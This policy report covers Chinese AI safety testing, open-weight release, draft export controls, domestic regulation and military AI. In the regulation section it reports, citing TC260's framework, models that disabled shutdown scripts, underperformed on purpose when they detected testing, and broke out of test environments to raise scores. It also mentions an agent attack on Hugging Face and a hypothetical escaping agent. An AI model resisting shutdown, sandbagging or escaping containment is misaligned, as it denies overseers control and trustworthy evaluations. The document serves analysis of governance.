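A shortage of money and chips probably matters too. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, and a company with few processors may prefer to use them for catching up. Still, some safety tests are cheap. Ten runs of The Last Ones on GLM-5.2 would cost about $460 at advertised prices, and ExploitBench is public. Building new tests and hiring people who understand the results costs much more. But having money doesn't guarantee that a company will be careful, since xAI got an F even though it could afford the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of.

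Differences in disclosure explain much of the gap in company grades, but they can't explain the gap in the models' behaviour, because CAISI, AISI and FAR.AI tested the models directly. That gap probably reflects how much effort each developer put into training its model to refuse harmful requests. Zhipu's results suggest that a Chinese company can do much better than DeepSeek has, even with open weights and few chips.

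A fairer comparison would test American and Chinese open-weight models of the same age without filters, then test each company's online service with its filters on. If the Chinese models still did clearly worse in both tests, the case for blaming nationality would be stronger than it is now.

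## Why China gives its models away, and why it may now restrict them

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders test the models without their filters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their best models private. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding the country's most advanced models to its list of export-controlled technologies. The proposal would give officials a say in open release but wouldn't end it.

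### What companies and the state gain

Many foreign customers hesitate to send confidential documents to a server in China. A German law firm that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own computers, so the documents never leave the building. ChinaTalk (2026) argues that Chinese companies gave up revenue by releasing weights and, in return, won trust, users around the world and a recognised brand.

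Publishing models also suits companies that are short of chips, because people who download a model run it on their own processors, while every answer from a paid online service uses the developer's. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips probably strengthens this motive, because it seems, from National Law Review's description, to leave foreign companies free to run a downloaded Chinese model themselves.

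The government praised open-source AI in its 2026 Government Work Report, the premier's annual report to the national legislature. (Strictly, "open source" means that the training code and data are public as well as the weights, but people in China often use the term when only the weights are.) Free models help AI Plus because a county hospital or a small factory can use one without paying the developer for each answer. When one company publishes a method, others don't have to use scarce chips to rediscover it. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute says China also has a foreign policy aim, to provide cheap AI to poorer countries.

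Alibaba's Qwen is the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. A Bloomberg report from August 2026, linked in Сизов's (2026) *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*, put Alibaba's total at 3 billion downloads, ahead of Meta and Google. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, because one company may download the same model many times. But in October DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. That ranking excludes people who use OpenAI or Anthropic directly, so it overstates the Chinese share of all use.

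### What nobody can take back

Published weights let independent researchers examine a model directly, alter it, look for hidden behaviour and repeat one another's tests without asking the developer.

Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, has used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for defence. A company investigating a break-in may need to feed stolen passwords, customer records and samples of the attacker's code into a model. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the data stays there, and a supplier's filter can't block the work for looking like hacking.

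Criminals can also use the privacy of running a model on their own computers. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Anthropic can close the account of a customer who does this and can tighten a model's safeguards for everyone overnight, but DeepSeek can do neither to a copy on somebody else's computer. Even if it published a safer version the next day, the attackers could keep using the old one.

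Anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, so some Chinese developers have begun to leave out dangerous skills. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba filtered material on attacking computers out of part of the training data for Qwen4-Max, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. Teaching a model a skill it never learned should be harder than training it to stop refusing, though someone with the right data could still do it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, says the method balances cost and effectiveness well but isn't perfect.

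It may also make the model less useful to defenders, who need many of the same skills. Alibaba claims that Qwen4-Max keeps its defensive abilities.

The best argument that open release has been tolerable so far is that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking, which gives defenders time to fix flaws. This argument weakens as Chinese developers catch up. If one of them published the world's most capable hacking model, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day, and attackers could exploit flaws before organizations such as hospitals installed the updates that fix them.

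### The draft export rules

China's commerce ministry has revised its catalogue of controlled technologies regularly since 2001. Companies may not export some of these technologies at all and need a licence to export others. ChinaTalk notes that recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, which China dominates. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 more entries: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a law firm founded in Beijing, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries. The table follows the summary in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

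| Field | Export banned | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI that helps to find flaws in software, above set benchmarks |
| Models | Models offered as a service after training on China's "core data" | Models offered as a service after training on "important data"; the core technology of very large or leading models |
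| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set levels in planning, using tools or working together |
| Fake media | Systems at least 95% accurate at verifying content in data that crosses China's borders | Detectors that are at least 98% accurate |
| Voice and language | None | Voice identification; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
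| Hardware | None | Design technology for certain AI and memory chips; methods of running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

Core data is information whose leak could seriously threaten political security, the economy or social order. Important data is a lower category. That entry doesn't cover a model trained on important data if the data is lawfully public. It also doesn't cover a model if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer meets other conditions, such as ensuring that the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers. This allowance is quite generous, since a model trained on 30 trillion tokens could include 30 billion tokens of important data.

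The public could comment until 15 November, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft on 17 November, as did Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) on 1 December and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) on 3 December. However, both law firms may have written their articles before the comment period ended.

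### Which models the thresholds would catch

The entry on very large or leading models matters most for open release. It covers a model's weights, but also its source code, its architecture, important intermediate versions and the techniques that make it faster to train or run. A model falls under it by meeting any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
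- it ranks in the world's top ten on some recognised measure at the time of export.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on important data. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the data test as a separate entry, which would make the rules much broader because a large model would need a licence regardless of its training data.

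According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had met the first test by 20 October, and the largest training runs used about a fifth of the threshold. The second test covers more of them because mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 71 billion per token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so Qwen4-Max would reach 10^26 operations only after about 235 trillion tokens. A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for each token would reach it after 7 trillion. A limit on compute alone would therefore miss most of China's best models. But a developer might keep a model to 1.9 trillion parameters to avoid the paperwork.

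Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, so it meets the second test and would be a controlled model. But the draft exempts AI technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, and Kimi K3's weights are already public, so anyone abroad could keep downloading them. Moonshot would need a licence only to send abroad what it has kept private, such as its training code.

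DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is smaller and fails the first two tests, but it might meet the third. That test would count rankings of overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency and other qualities, so read literally, it could put a model under control for being one of the ten safest in the world. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. If the ministries accept OpenRouter's, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash qualified in October because it ranked first for use. Colville thinks the ministries might, since Xinhua and People's Daily already cite OpenRouter as evidence of Chinese models' popularity abroad.

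Here too the exemption would protect the weights DeepSeek has already published, but it is less clear how the rules would treat software that works with the model. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently. Under the final rules, a similar tool might need a licence before publication if it supported a top-ten model. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish their biggest models before the rules take effect.

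### Automatic licences and compulsory registration

Publishing a new model above a threshold would normally require a licence, because the model isn't public yet. The ministries promise an "automatic licence" for this, which a company could get almost as soon as it reported the release. Automatic licences would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards, and data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. They wouldn't be available for the banned technologies.

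Nobody yet knows how automatic these licences would be. Chinese law provides for automatic licences for goods, which Colville says usually take ten working days, but it has no established procedure for technology. He expects officials to let open releases continue and to use the licences mainly to monitor them. Because rivals release new models every few weeks, a delay of ten working days would be a nuisance, while a delay of six months would make a model out of date before its release.

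For other exports, the rules would depend on who ends up holding the technology. Suppose a Malaysian bank wants to use an unpublished Chinese model with 3 trillion parameters. The commerce ministry says that using the model through an app or over the internet wouldn't count as exporting it. Installing it on the bank's own servers would count, and the developer would need a licence. If the developer ran the model in its own data centre in Malaysia, it could apply for an automatic licence.

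One part of the announcement has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register exports of any listed technology with the commerce ministry before making them, including exports they had begun but not finished by that date. The rule covers selling the technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad and putting its owner under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies don't need the ministry's approval to register, and the requirement will last until the revised catalogue takes effect.

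ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a system in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to license. The form has questions about the recipient, the intended use, and exports made without a contract. The last question may be aimed at open releases, in which the developer doesn't know who the recipients are.

### The Manus case

The duty to register changes of control closely matches the case of Manus, a start-up sold to Meta. Manus had moved to Singapore before the sale, but China's commerce ministry still examined the deal, the NDRC led a security review, and officials used their powers over investment to undo it.

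The draft would give officials another way to stop such a deal. It treats a transfer of control to a foreign owner as an export of the company's technology, even if no file crosses a border. A start-up with listed technology would therefore need a licence before a foreign company could buy it. ChinaTalk concludes that a company could no longer escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its headquarters abroad, as Manus did.

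This will probably make Chinese AI start-ups less attractive to foreign investors, who often hope to sell their shares to a larger company. Some founders may then turn to state-backed funds, as DeepSeek has done. China stood to lose Manus's engineers and their methods. The decision is hard to explain as a measure against misuse, since the buyer was a large American company already developing its own AI.

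### Know-how, misuse or leverage

Protecting know-how explains more of the draft than any other motive. Foreigners may use a restricted model over the internet but may not take it apart, and the ministry says products made with the listed technologies remain uncontrolled. The solar entries, such as a method of making silicon wafers no more than 70 micrometres thick, have little to do with AI misuse. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the catalogue should prevent "the outflow of core technologies". Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property affects national security, so he may not see protecting know-how and protecting national security as separate aims.

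The automatic licence for open releases does not fit this explanation well, because a published model gives away a good deal of know-how. But developers usually keep their training data and code, so Beijing may think it can let companies release their models without giving away what they need to build the next ones.

The ministry itself puts preventing misuse first. It says non-state groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and that it wants AI to remain under human control. The ban on AI that writes malicious code fits this aim well, as does the ban, in the draft's biomedical section, on exporting techniques that give disease-causing microbes new abilities. Tencent's Yao Shunyu said in November that models' hacking ability would soon make it "actually possible to do harm".

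The rest of the AI list fits less well. Parameter and user counts are poor measures of danger, and the published terms of the automatic licence don't mention a safety test. A hacking model below the ban's thresholds could be released worldwide with the ministry's automatic approval.

Ding and Anderson connect the reduced hacking abilities of recent models with the proposed ban, and companies do have a reason to keep their models well within its limits. But Zhipu carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. The decision not to publish Qwen4-Max's weights is even weaker evidence of the draft's influence. Alibaba also withheld Qwen3-Max's weights in 2025, and withholding weights helps a company sell access to its best model.

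Beijing could also use the catalogue to pressure other countries. It added algorithms to the list in 2020, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner sold its American business. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that Beijing has suspended its controls on gallium and germanium for the United States until 27 January 2027, so it can lift such measures and, by implication, reimpose them. On 30 November it announced that exports of advanced humanoid robots would need licences, months after Washington had restricted foreign ones. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, quoted in The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), sees a systematic effort to control technologies in which Chinese companies are important. Beijing can also use the rules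 to reward friends, as the ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

Colville is right that the draft would let officials delay or block the best open models, but that power would be weaker than their power over minerals. A chip factory that runs out of gallium has to stop, while a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. A ban would hurt foreign users only gradually, as their copies fell behind newer models, and would hurt Alibaba and Moonshot sooner, because they would start losing the foreign users they had given up revenue to win.

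## Whether Chinese regulation reaches catastrophic risk

The draft export rules would give officials a say when a model leaves China. Domestic rules apply earlier, while a company is deciding how to build the model and who may use it. China has more of these rules than the United States, but regulators wrote most of the binding ones when they were worried about what a chatbot might say, before agents could do much harm.

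### The case that control makes China careful

The Party distrusts any technology it can't control, and an AI system that ignored its operators would threaten the Party as much as anyone. Chinese officials can also stop a company without winning a vote or a court case. If they became convinced a model was dangerous, they could probably act faster than most governments.

Some senior leaders talk as though safety and speed go together. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven top leaders and head of its science commission, compared safety to the brakes that a driver needs before pressing the accelerator. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, he also called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect.

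Chinese regulators have held companies back before. In 2023 developers delayed new models for three to six months while officials wrote a rule on generative AI and worked through the first approvals, which were in effect licences. Matt Sheehan describes this delay in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, and thinks China has built about as good a system as any country could for handling a new threat like AI hacking. It already has staff and testing routines that it could use if its leaders came to fear hacking as much as they fear forbidden speech. He thinks the Trump administration, by contrast, fumbled its response to Mythos for months.

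The United States can also halt a product. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, points out in the same discussion that Washington took Anthropic's Claude Fable offline and that no Chinese rule has had a comparable effect on a developer worldwide. China's advantage is that its regulators routinely see public AI services before launch, though how much protection this gives depends on what they look for.

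### From forbidden speech to loss of control

China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), officials were mainly concerned with "content security", or keeping the internet within the Party's limits. The safety tests in the 2023 rule on generative AI had the same purpose. In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for an AI safety supervision system in a passage on public dangers such as pandemics, but the official explanation of that decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms.

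Warnings about loss of control came mainly from Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a standards body guided by the cyberspace regulator. In September 2024 it published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee's experts wouldn't rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. A year later they added that this could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

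The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes some of these dangers as having already happened. Citing industry reports, the committee describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others that detected they were being tested and did badly on purpose. It also describes models that broke out of a closed environment and into real systems to raise their test scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads.

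The table shows how much legal force each step has.

| Date | Document or speech | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Binding rule | Duties on training data, content and filing for public services |
| September 2024 | Safety Framework 1.0 | Guidance | AI that copies itself and seeks power |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping to the Politburo | Speech | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
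| September 2025 | Safety Framework 2.0 | Guidance | A principle of "preventing loss of control" |
| 2025 | Revised Cybersecurity Law | Binding law | A clause on AI, with no new duties for companies |
| February 2026 | Safety benchmark from CAICT, an industry ministry institute | Test | Deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Policy plan | Risk management over a system's whole life |
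| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Guidance; compulsory standards to follow | "Operational loss of control" |
| July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | Speech | Loss of control of AI, by name |
| September 2026 | Safety Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Self-improvement, deceived testers and escapes |

Only the 2023 measures and the Cybersecurity Law are binding, and neither requires companies to test whether they could lose control of their models. The law's AI clause adds no duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

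Guidance still has some effect in China. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that the framework isn't compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick. A company that needs the regulator's goodwill for its next launch therefore has a reason to follow the framework. Parts of it may also become binding later, since TC260 writes standards too.

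Xi's language has become more specific. The Five-Year Plan includes, almost word for word, his April 2025 request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as AI Safety in China noted. In January 2026 he spoke to the Politburo about loss of control in future technologies generally, and in July he made his first known use of the term for AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. When Xi raises a subject publicly, it becomes safer for officials below him to raise it too.

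It's less clear what he meant by "controllable", which in Chinese policy can describe technology that the Party controls politically, that hackers can't get into, or that China makes itself. DigiChina doubts that the leaders are worried about AI pursuing goals its makers never intended. The Five-Year Plan doesn't settle the matter, because the only dangers it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. A major state-affiliated think tank was more explicit in late 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it accepted that AGI could escape human control but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely to happen soon. That assessment predates the incidents of summer 2026.

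The industry ministry's institutes don't agree on what to test either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added "frontier safety", including self-awareness and deception, to its benchmark in February. In July another institute under the ministry began recruiting companies to build a separate benchmark. It will cover 31 risks and measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Value alignment could include some tests for loss of control, but none of the six categories is about hacking or biological weapons.

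### One model, from training to accident

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to build a model that can break into computer networks as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview can.

The main binding rule during training is the 2023 Interim Measures, which set duties concerning training data and the people who label it, and let regulators inspect the data and the algorithms. But these duties fall on companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. The Hangzhou company hasn't launched anything yet, so it has little to comply with, although regulators can examine how it trained the model after it launches. As Zhao describes them, the measures don't require the company to seek approval for a large training run or test the half-finished model for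 hacking skills. TC260 asks developers to check safety during training, but no outside evaluator has a right to observe those checks.

The company then uses agents running on the model to work on its own code and research. The binding rules on AI cover this stage least, because the company is still not serving the public. If an agent broke into another network, ordinary laws against hacking would apply, but only after the event. In detailed published advice on managing agents, TC260 recommends that developers give each one its own identity and as few permissions as possible, have a person approve risky actions, and cancel an agent's login details once it is no longer in use. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* aptly compares this to a personnel system.

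China's AI rules cover internal testing least, yet accidents like the July attack on Hugging Face begin at that stage. American law is no stricter on this point, since Amodei's plan to put inspectors inside AI companies is only a proposal.

Regulators pay much more attention when the company wants to launch a chatbot. It may first have to pass a security assessment and file the service with the cyberspace regulator. Sheehan says the process is now closer to registration than to licensing, though companies must still run many tests and submit the results. Nearly all of this testing concerns politics and social issues. A model could give an approved answer to every question about Chinese history and still be very good at breaking into computer systems. After the launch, the company has to label AI-generated content, keep out forbidden material and protect its users.

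Selling the model as an agent could bring further duties. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the NDRC and the industry ministry told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final decision. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, the three agencies foresee compulsory standards, filing with the government and product recalls in high-risk fields such as health care and public safety, while low-risk fields would regulate themselves. A recall couldn't reach copies of the model that customers had already downloaded. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that officials were still drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety in September.

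Under these rules, a company that releases its model cautiously could face fewer checks than a rival launching an ordinary chatbot. If the Hangzhou company gave its model only to selected partners, as Anthropic first did with Mythos Preview, it might not count as serving the public. It's also unclear what regulators would require of the company if it only published the weights, apart from the licence proposed in the export draft.

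Finally, one of the model's agents might escape and spread through other companies' computers. According to Cowhig (2026), in *Preventing AI Doomsday?*, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, sometimes within one to four hours, and can be punished for hiding them. Cowhig got this from ChatGPT, so the exact deadlines deserve some caution. If they are right, and the company noticed the escape at once, the regulator would hear about an agent that doubled its number of infected machines every six hours before the first doubling.

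A near miss is harder to classify. If an agent tried to escape and a firewall stopped it, no other company would have suffered an attack, and the Hangzhou company might decide it had nothing to report. Regulators would then miss a warning that came before any harm was done.

China's emergency planning for AI is at an early stage. Officials have had a guide to emergency response since 2025, but Concordia AI found that it covers the risks of frontier models only briefly. In March 2026 Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called in People's Daily for an emergency system that would bring several departments together and hold regular drills. This suggests that China had no such system or that he didn't trust the one it had.

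### An association without inspectors

The Hangzhou company would not have to deal with the China AI Safety and Development Association at any point. The association debuted in February 2025 at an AI summit in Paris, where it presented itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Its phone number and address belong to Tsinghua University. Unlike those institutes, it showed no sign of testing models when Singer and his co-authors studied it in mid-2025, though some of its members do test them.

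Singer and colleagues think Beijing backs the association mainly because it wants a place in international discussions. Because the association is a network, it also lets the government avoid choosing one institution to lead the work at home. One member, a body under the industry ministry, has little to do with AI safety and may have been included to argue for the industry's growth.

The association does have access to powerful people. Andrew Yao, one of its leading figures, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer and his co-authors think the group may have influenced a speech by Xi in 2025, but they don't claim to have proved it, and the speech may have had other influences. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, later warned in public that AI could escape control by improving itself, according to Concordia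 AI's *World AI Conference Recap*.

The association may also lose its main job. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that the World AI Cooperation Organization will replace it as China's main channel for international work on AI safety. The association would then only give advice, which the government can ignore.

### Whose models officials fear

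On 13 September 2026 the State Security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He wanted China to strengthen AI security across the board. Chen's ministry deals with foreign spies, so it is unsurprising that he focused on foreign models before those of Chinese companies such as Alibaba.

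Others outside his ministry share his view of the danger, though. TC260's list of risks inherent in AI includes invented answers, poisoned training data, and foreign export controls that cut off chips and software, so its definition makes Washington a source of AI risk.

Other officials do see a danger at home. The May guidelines are for developers in China, and CAICT tests Chinese models. Wang Lihong's warning about models escaping from test environments didn't single out American ones. On 15 September the foreign ministry called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

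Officials who mainly fear an American hacking model will want better defences, and probably an equally capable Chinese model to help build them, while those who fear losing control of any advanced model have a reason to slow that work down. The record suggests the security ministry leans towards the first concern and the standards experts towards the second. The leadership may not have chosen between them. In the spring of 2026, a guest in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials hadn't made up their minds about it.

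### Growth, secrecy and the off switch

Officials who write about safety usually write about growth too. TC260 calls innovation and development "the first priority" in the same paragraph in which it asks for research on catastrophic risk. It also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision and would escape liability under certain conditions. The May guidelines on agents combine the safety duties with a goal of 70 per cent adoption in major industries by 2027, and list 19 uses for officials to promote.

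The industry's own promises also combine security with faster adoption. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent signed a voluntary pact on AI agents, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Its eight measures include strengthening security and getting agents into factories and businesses faster.

As AI spreads through China's economy, regulators will find it harder to shut systems down. In 2023, a regulator who delayed a chatbot inconvenienced one company and some people curious to try it. By 2030, if the government meets its targets, switching off a faulty model could interrupt work in thousands of hospitals and factories, and the official who gave the order would have to answer for the lost output. That official might still act after a visible disaster, but would find it much harder to act on a worrying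 test result, even though stopping at that stage would do the most good.

Secrecy also weakens the off switch. Cybersecurity rules require companies to report incidents to the authorities, but the public may hear nothing. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China believes that Beijing takes AI risk seriously. Even so, Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests, based on the government's handling of COVID-19, that after a major AI incident Beijing would not share what had happened. Officials might still contain an accident inside one Chinese company, but foreign companies running the same model would get no warning.

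TC260's account of escapes from test environments drew on published reports, the best known of which were American. Its experts would have had much less material if they had relied only on Chinese disclosures.

China has the better system for stopping a product before its launch, but it hasn't yet used that system to address catastrophic risk. It could do so without a new AI law by adding hacking and loss of control to the tests companies already submit. Rules for agents that companies use internally would take more work, because the current system is based on registering public services.

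Regulators may not have much time. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a TC260 report that proposes eight new standards for agents and gives priority to six of them over the next one to two years. A co-founder of Zhipu has promised a Chinese model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expects one by February 2027. If either is right, the model will probably arrive before most of the standards.

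## AI in the Chinese military and the risk of escalation

China's binding rules on AI apply mainly to companies that serve the public, so they hardly affect military uses such as finding targets. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants AI to help it track American ships, direct drones and make decisions faster than its enemies. The danger for both China and the United States is that a commander in a crisis could act on an AI system's mistake before anyone has time to notice it.

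### What the PLA wants

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation means modern machinery and equipment, and "informatisation" means connecting them with networks and data. In the third stage, "intelligentisation", AI analyses the data so that officers can decide sooner and strike more precisely. The PLA is working on the last two stages at once. It was still developing its theory of intelligentised warfare in 2024, according to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

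The PLA's main concept for a war with the United States is "multi-domain precision warfare". Sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space would feed a single network. AI would search the data for weak points in the American forces, such as a communications link or a command post, and a central command would attack them with all available forces. This makes military sense because forces that can't see or communicate can't fight well. But it also means attacking the equipment American commanders would use to find out what was happening.

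The most detailed evidence of what PLA units want comes from their requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Some were for decision-support systems, software that gathers information and helps officers choose what to do. Some units wanted programs that search news reports, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension. Others wanted help setting military objectives and allocating resources.

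The targeting requests were mostly about finding, identifying and tracking targets. Many aimed at American strengths, for example by using AI to recognise submarines from sonar data or to work out a satellite's orbit.

One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. If one person spent ten seconds on each aircraft, checking them all would take over 13 minutes, so the software would have to make many of the decisions. China displayed some of the hardware at a military parade in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the parade featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets.

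The PLA also wants AI for propaganda and deception. One request described a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages that operators could use to put one person's face on another's body. Another was for portable deepfake equipment to use in Tibet.

### How far military-civil fusion works

China's state-owned arms makers have struggled to develop AI themselves. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the PLA draws on civilian companies and universities, and the government tries to make the arms makers compete with them. Xi Jinping made the policy a national strategy in 2015.

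McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 different winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice. Of these, 243 were companies that declare no state ownership, and two thirds of those companies were founded after 2010.

These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But the state-owned companies received most of the money, $243 million compared with $101 million for the newer suppliers. The average contract for a state-owned company was worth about $747,000, more than four times the average for a newer supplier. So the pool of suppliers has widened, as the policy intended, more for small contracts than for large ones.

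It is unclear how much of this the policy caused, since a young company might sell to the army simply because the army pays well. Companies that declare no state ownership may also have close ties to the state. iFlytek Digital, the most successful of them, won 20 contracts, including one for a decision-support system. It used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, which the science ministry put on its national AI team in 2017, and iFlytek executives reportedly still own it.

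The 2,090 contracts with a published price totaled $536 million over two years, which is small next to China's military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. The secret contracts could be worth far more.

### Commercial models in military hands

The PLA can also use a civilian company's work without the company's help, by adapting an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Alibaba. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes several such requests. In August 2025 a unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted DeepSeek built into a training ground for hackers, with a function for "intelligent attack".

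Chinese military researchers use American models too. Taipei Times (2024) carried a Reuters report on ChatBIT, a military question-answering program that six researchers had built on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Two of their three institutions belonged to the PLA's leading research body. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that researchers had trained military systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The resulting models are small enough for the researchers to run themselves, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*.

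PLA units also keep asking for American chips. The data company WireScreen found 177 procurement records that mention Nvidia's A100, which Washington barred from China in October 2022. It found that export controls had caused shortages and failed tenders. In Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, an Nvidia spokesman replied that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the records show.

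The PLA would need far fewer chips to run a finished model than to train its own frontier model. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to do research with a DeepSeek model of 70 billion parameters and a smaller one from Alibaba. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which just fits into the memory of two H100s.

### What a tender proves

A request for bids shows that a particular unit wanted a system at a particular time. An award notice also shows that a supplier agreed to provide it. Neither shows that the system arrived, that it worked or that soldiers used it.

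In November 2024, the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that Reuters couldn't find out whether anyone had supplied them. State media have shown armed robot dogs in military drills. Unlike the tender, those pictures show that the PLA has such machines, but they don't show how much the dogs can do without an operator.

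Most of the requests in the 2026 study look like trials. They had small budgets and often a deadline of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Some are ambiguous because the Chinese term for "target detection" can also mean ordinary object detection. The study could exaggerate the PLA's progress by including ideas that failed, or understate it because it leaves out classified documents and so may miss the best systems.

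Outsiders will struggle to check the details. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues don't cite them individually because they are sensitive. Similarly, Reuters found its own evidence supporting the Jamestown Foundation's research on military use of DeepSeek but couldn't verify every tender, according to Taipei Times (2025).

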